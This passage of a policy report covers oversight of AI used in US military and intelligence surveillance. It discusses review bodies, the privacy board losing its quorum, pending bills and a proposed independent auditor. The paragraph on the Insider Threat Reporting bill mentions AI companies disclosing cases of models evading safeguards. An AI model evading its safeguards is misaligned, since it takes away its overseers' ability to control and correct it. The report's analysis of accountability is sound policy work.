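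The Justice Department's National Security Division has a narrower role. Its lawyers review searches of Section 702 data, so they could discover that an agency was running a model on intercepted messages without following the search rules. They have no similar duty to review purchased data. Their regular checks would not cover the Pittsburgh file, even though the same analyst might use the same model on both.

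The congressional intelligence committees can ask about any kind of data, because agencies must keep them informed of intelligence activities. They can hold closed hearings and cut a program's funding, but they can't immediately suspend an analyst's access. The executive branch's new controls on Pentagon staff's and contractors' contact with Congress make it harder for the committees to hear about a problem from anyone except an agency's leaders.

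The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has cleared staff and experience with military contracts. It can sue most agencies that refuse to hand over records, but not over records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The law generally requires prototype agreements that pay more than $5 million to include a clause letting the GAO examine the company's records. OpenAI's 2025 agreement is worth up to $200 million, so it probably needs the clause, even though the Pentagon committed just under $2 million when it made the award.

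Outside experts have trouble helping while the FISA court's rulings stay secret. The court's March 2026 ruling, which reportedly criticized the tools that analysts use on intercepted messages, is directly relevant to any company supplying AI for that work. The government missed the September legal deadline for declassifying it (Baratta, 2026, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*). By late November the ruling was still secret, and the privacy group EPIC had sued for its release (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*).

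Laperruque (2026), in the Just Security article *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct. The missed deadline supports the claim that it broke the law. The motive is harder to establish, since disagreement among reviewers about what they can safely release may also explain the delay.

### A privacy board with one member

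Congress made the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) independent in 2007, after the executive branch interfered with an earlier version. Its members can examine classified programs and publish what they find. The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum.

On January 21, 2025, the White House told two Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, to resign within two days. They refused, and the president fired them. The board's chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, was already due to leave, so the only remaining member was Beth Williams, a Republican. The Record reported that without a quorum the board could not open or close projects, though its staff could continue work that the full board had approved.

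LeBlanc and Felten sued, and their case went to Judge Reggie Walton, who had handled the NSA's phone records violations at the FISA court in 2009. Walton ruled in May 2025 that the president could remove them only for good cause and ordered the board to take them back, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. In July the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that order during the government's appeal. Two of the three judges on that panel, Katsas and Rao, later formed the majority against Anthropic.

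The appeals court then waited for the Supreme Court to decide *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). On June 29, 2026, the justices ruled 6-3 for the president. They held that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove members of agencies like the FTC, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) explains.

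The ruling badly weakens LeBlanc and Felten's case but may not end it. They can argue that their board mainly studies and advises, whereas the trade commission enforces the law. The D.C. Circuit had already doubted their case because the statute creating the board doesn't clearly protect its members from removal. The appeal was apparently still open on November 13, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the court to side with them.

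Winning the lawsuit would no longer restore the board's quorum. Felten's term had expired, and according to Walton's order, Felten could have stayed on until January 29, 2026 at the latest. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but if LeBlanc returned and Williams stayed, the board would have two members, one short of a quorum.

The board's staff have kept publishing. In an April 2026 report, they praised Section 702 and warned that the FBI might miss threats by searching too little. Critics quoted in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) dismissed the report as the work of a single member, and a board spokesperson replied that a full board had adopted the rules for such reports in October 2024. Staff can still criticize an agency. According to PCLOB's *Events and Press*, a later report found that the FBI's process for ranking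 domestic terrorism threats "lacks rigor and clarity".

The board's independence now depends on the president's tolerance. *Wyden Leads 11 Members of Congress Urging Appeals Court to Uphold Independence*, from Senator Wyden's office, describes a brief in which members of Congress argued that they could no longer assume the board's reports were nonpartisan if the president could fire board members at will. The board's mandate is also limited to counterterrorism, so even a full board might have no authority to examine the Pittsburgh file if the analyst was looking for foreign spies.

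### Bills that would put a limit into law

A statute could do several things that a contract can't. If Congress banned AI surveillance of Americans, a contract permitting "all lawful uses" would no longer allow it. The engineer in Pittsburgh's case would be reporting a violation of law, and inspectors general would have a clear rule to apply.

Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March 2026. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) describes a ban on three military uses of AI, including domestic mass surveillance. The ban's effect would depend on how the bill defined such surveillance. A summary in Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) describes a restriction on monitoring people without an "individualized legal basis". If the final text required a separate legal reason for each person, an agency could no longer trace every phone at a rally to find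 one foreign agent.

Other members proposed related limits:

- Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act would bar the Pentagon from using AI for domestic surveillance of Americans, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*.
- Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would restrict AI in some cases of mass surveillance, require detailed records of military decisions and protect whistleblowers, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout*.
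- An amendment by Representative Valerie Foushee, posted by the House Rules Committee, would stop the Pentagon from spending money on AI for domestic surveillance that requires a warrant under the Fourth Amendment. The secretary of defense would have to review the ban every year and report to Congress.

Foushee's amendment would leave the largest gap. The agencies maintain that they need no warrant for data they buy, so they could argue that the amendment doesn't cover location data they have bought. Its spending ban would still help, because the GAO advises Congress on whether agencies have spent money lawfully.

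If Congress enacts any of this, it will most likely do so through the yearly defense authorization bill. In June, Defense One (2026) reported that Slotkin planned to add her AI limits to it. According to her office's *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (2026), the Senate committee's version included three of her bills, but it is unclear whether the surveillance ban was one of them. Just Security wrote that the final bill was increasingly likely to contain substantive rules on military AI. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) was still comparing the House-passed version with the Senate committee's. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will die, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

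In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would instead make AI companies report to the Pentagon. According to Vincent, the bill would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to disclose their security practices, who can reach their model weights and any cases of models evading safeguards. They would also have to report incidents such as stolen weights within 72 hours, and serious flaws within seven days of finding them to be material. At least every 90 days, they would have to confirm that their information was still accurate.

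These duties could make the models safer, but they would give a vendor no new information about how the Pentagon uses them. Congress could impose similar deadlines on the Pentagon. For example, it could require agencies to tell an inspector general within 72 hours of finding forbidden surveillance, and to certify every 90 days which datasets their models can reach. If the Pentagon expects regular reporting from its suppliers, it would have difficulty arguing that such reporting is impractical.

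### Secrecy, delay and an outside auditor

The Pentagon objects mainly to limits on use. A senior defense official told Reuters that overly strict limits in AI contracts could "threaten military missions", according to the radio station WCBM. Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill* reports that officials also insist the department already complies with the rules Slotkin wants. Whether it does depends on how the department defines mass surveillance.

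Avoiding delay is a good reason not to make an officer wait for a vendor's approval during an operation, but it hardly justifies refusing an audit three months later. In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump told agencies not to let companies disable models or block their use, but an audit afterward does neither.

Secrecy is the harder objection to audits. A full log would show which people an agency was watching and what it didn't know about them, so a foreign spy would want it. Every extra reader adds some risk, even if they have a clearance, as Edward Snowden did when he was a contractor. An auditor could reduce the risk by working inside the agency's building, taking no records out and sending the vendor only a conclusion such as "no breach found" or "breach found, access suspended". Even a conclusion might reveal something if the program's existence were secret.

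The auditor could be independent of both the vendor and the agency. The FISA court has had a similar arrangement since 2015, when Congress told it to keep a list of outside lawyers and technical experts who could get clearances and advise its judges. This shows that independent people can work with some of the government's most sensitive surveillance records. But a judge appoints those experts, while an auditor under a vendor's contract would need the agency's consent to enter the building.

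The agency could end an inconvenient audit by withdrawing the auditor's clearance, a decision that courts rarely second-guess. A contract could name several replacements in advance and treat a refusal to admit any of them as a failed audit, to be reported to the inspector general and the intelligence committees.
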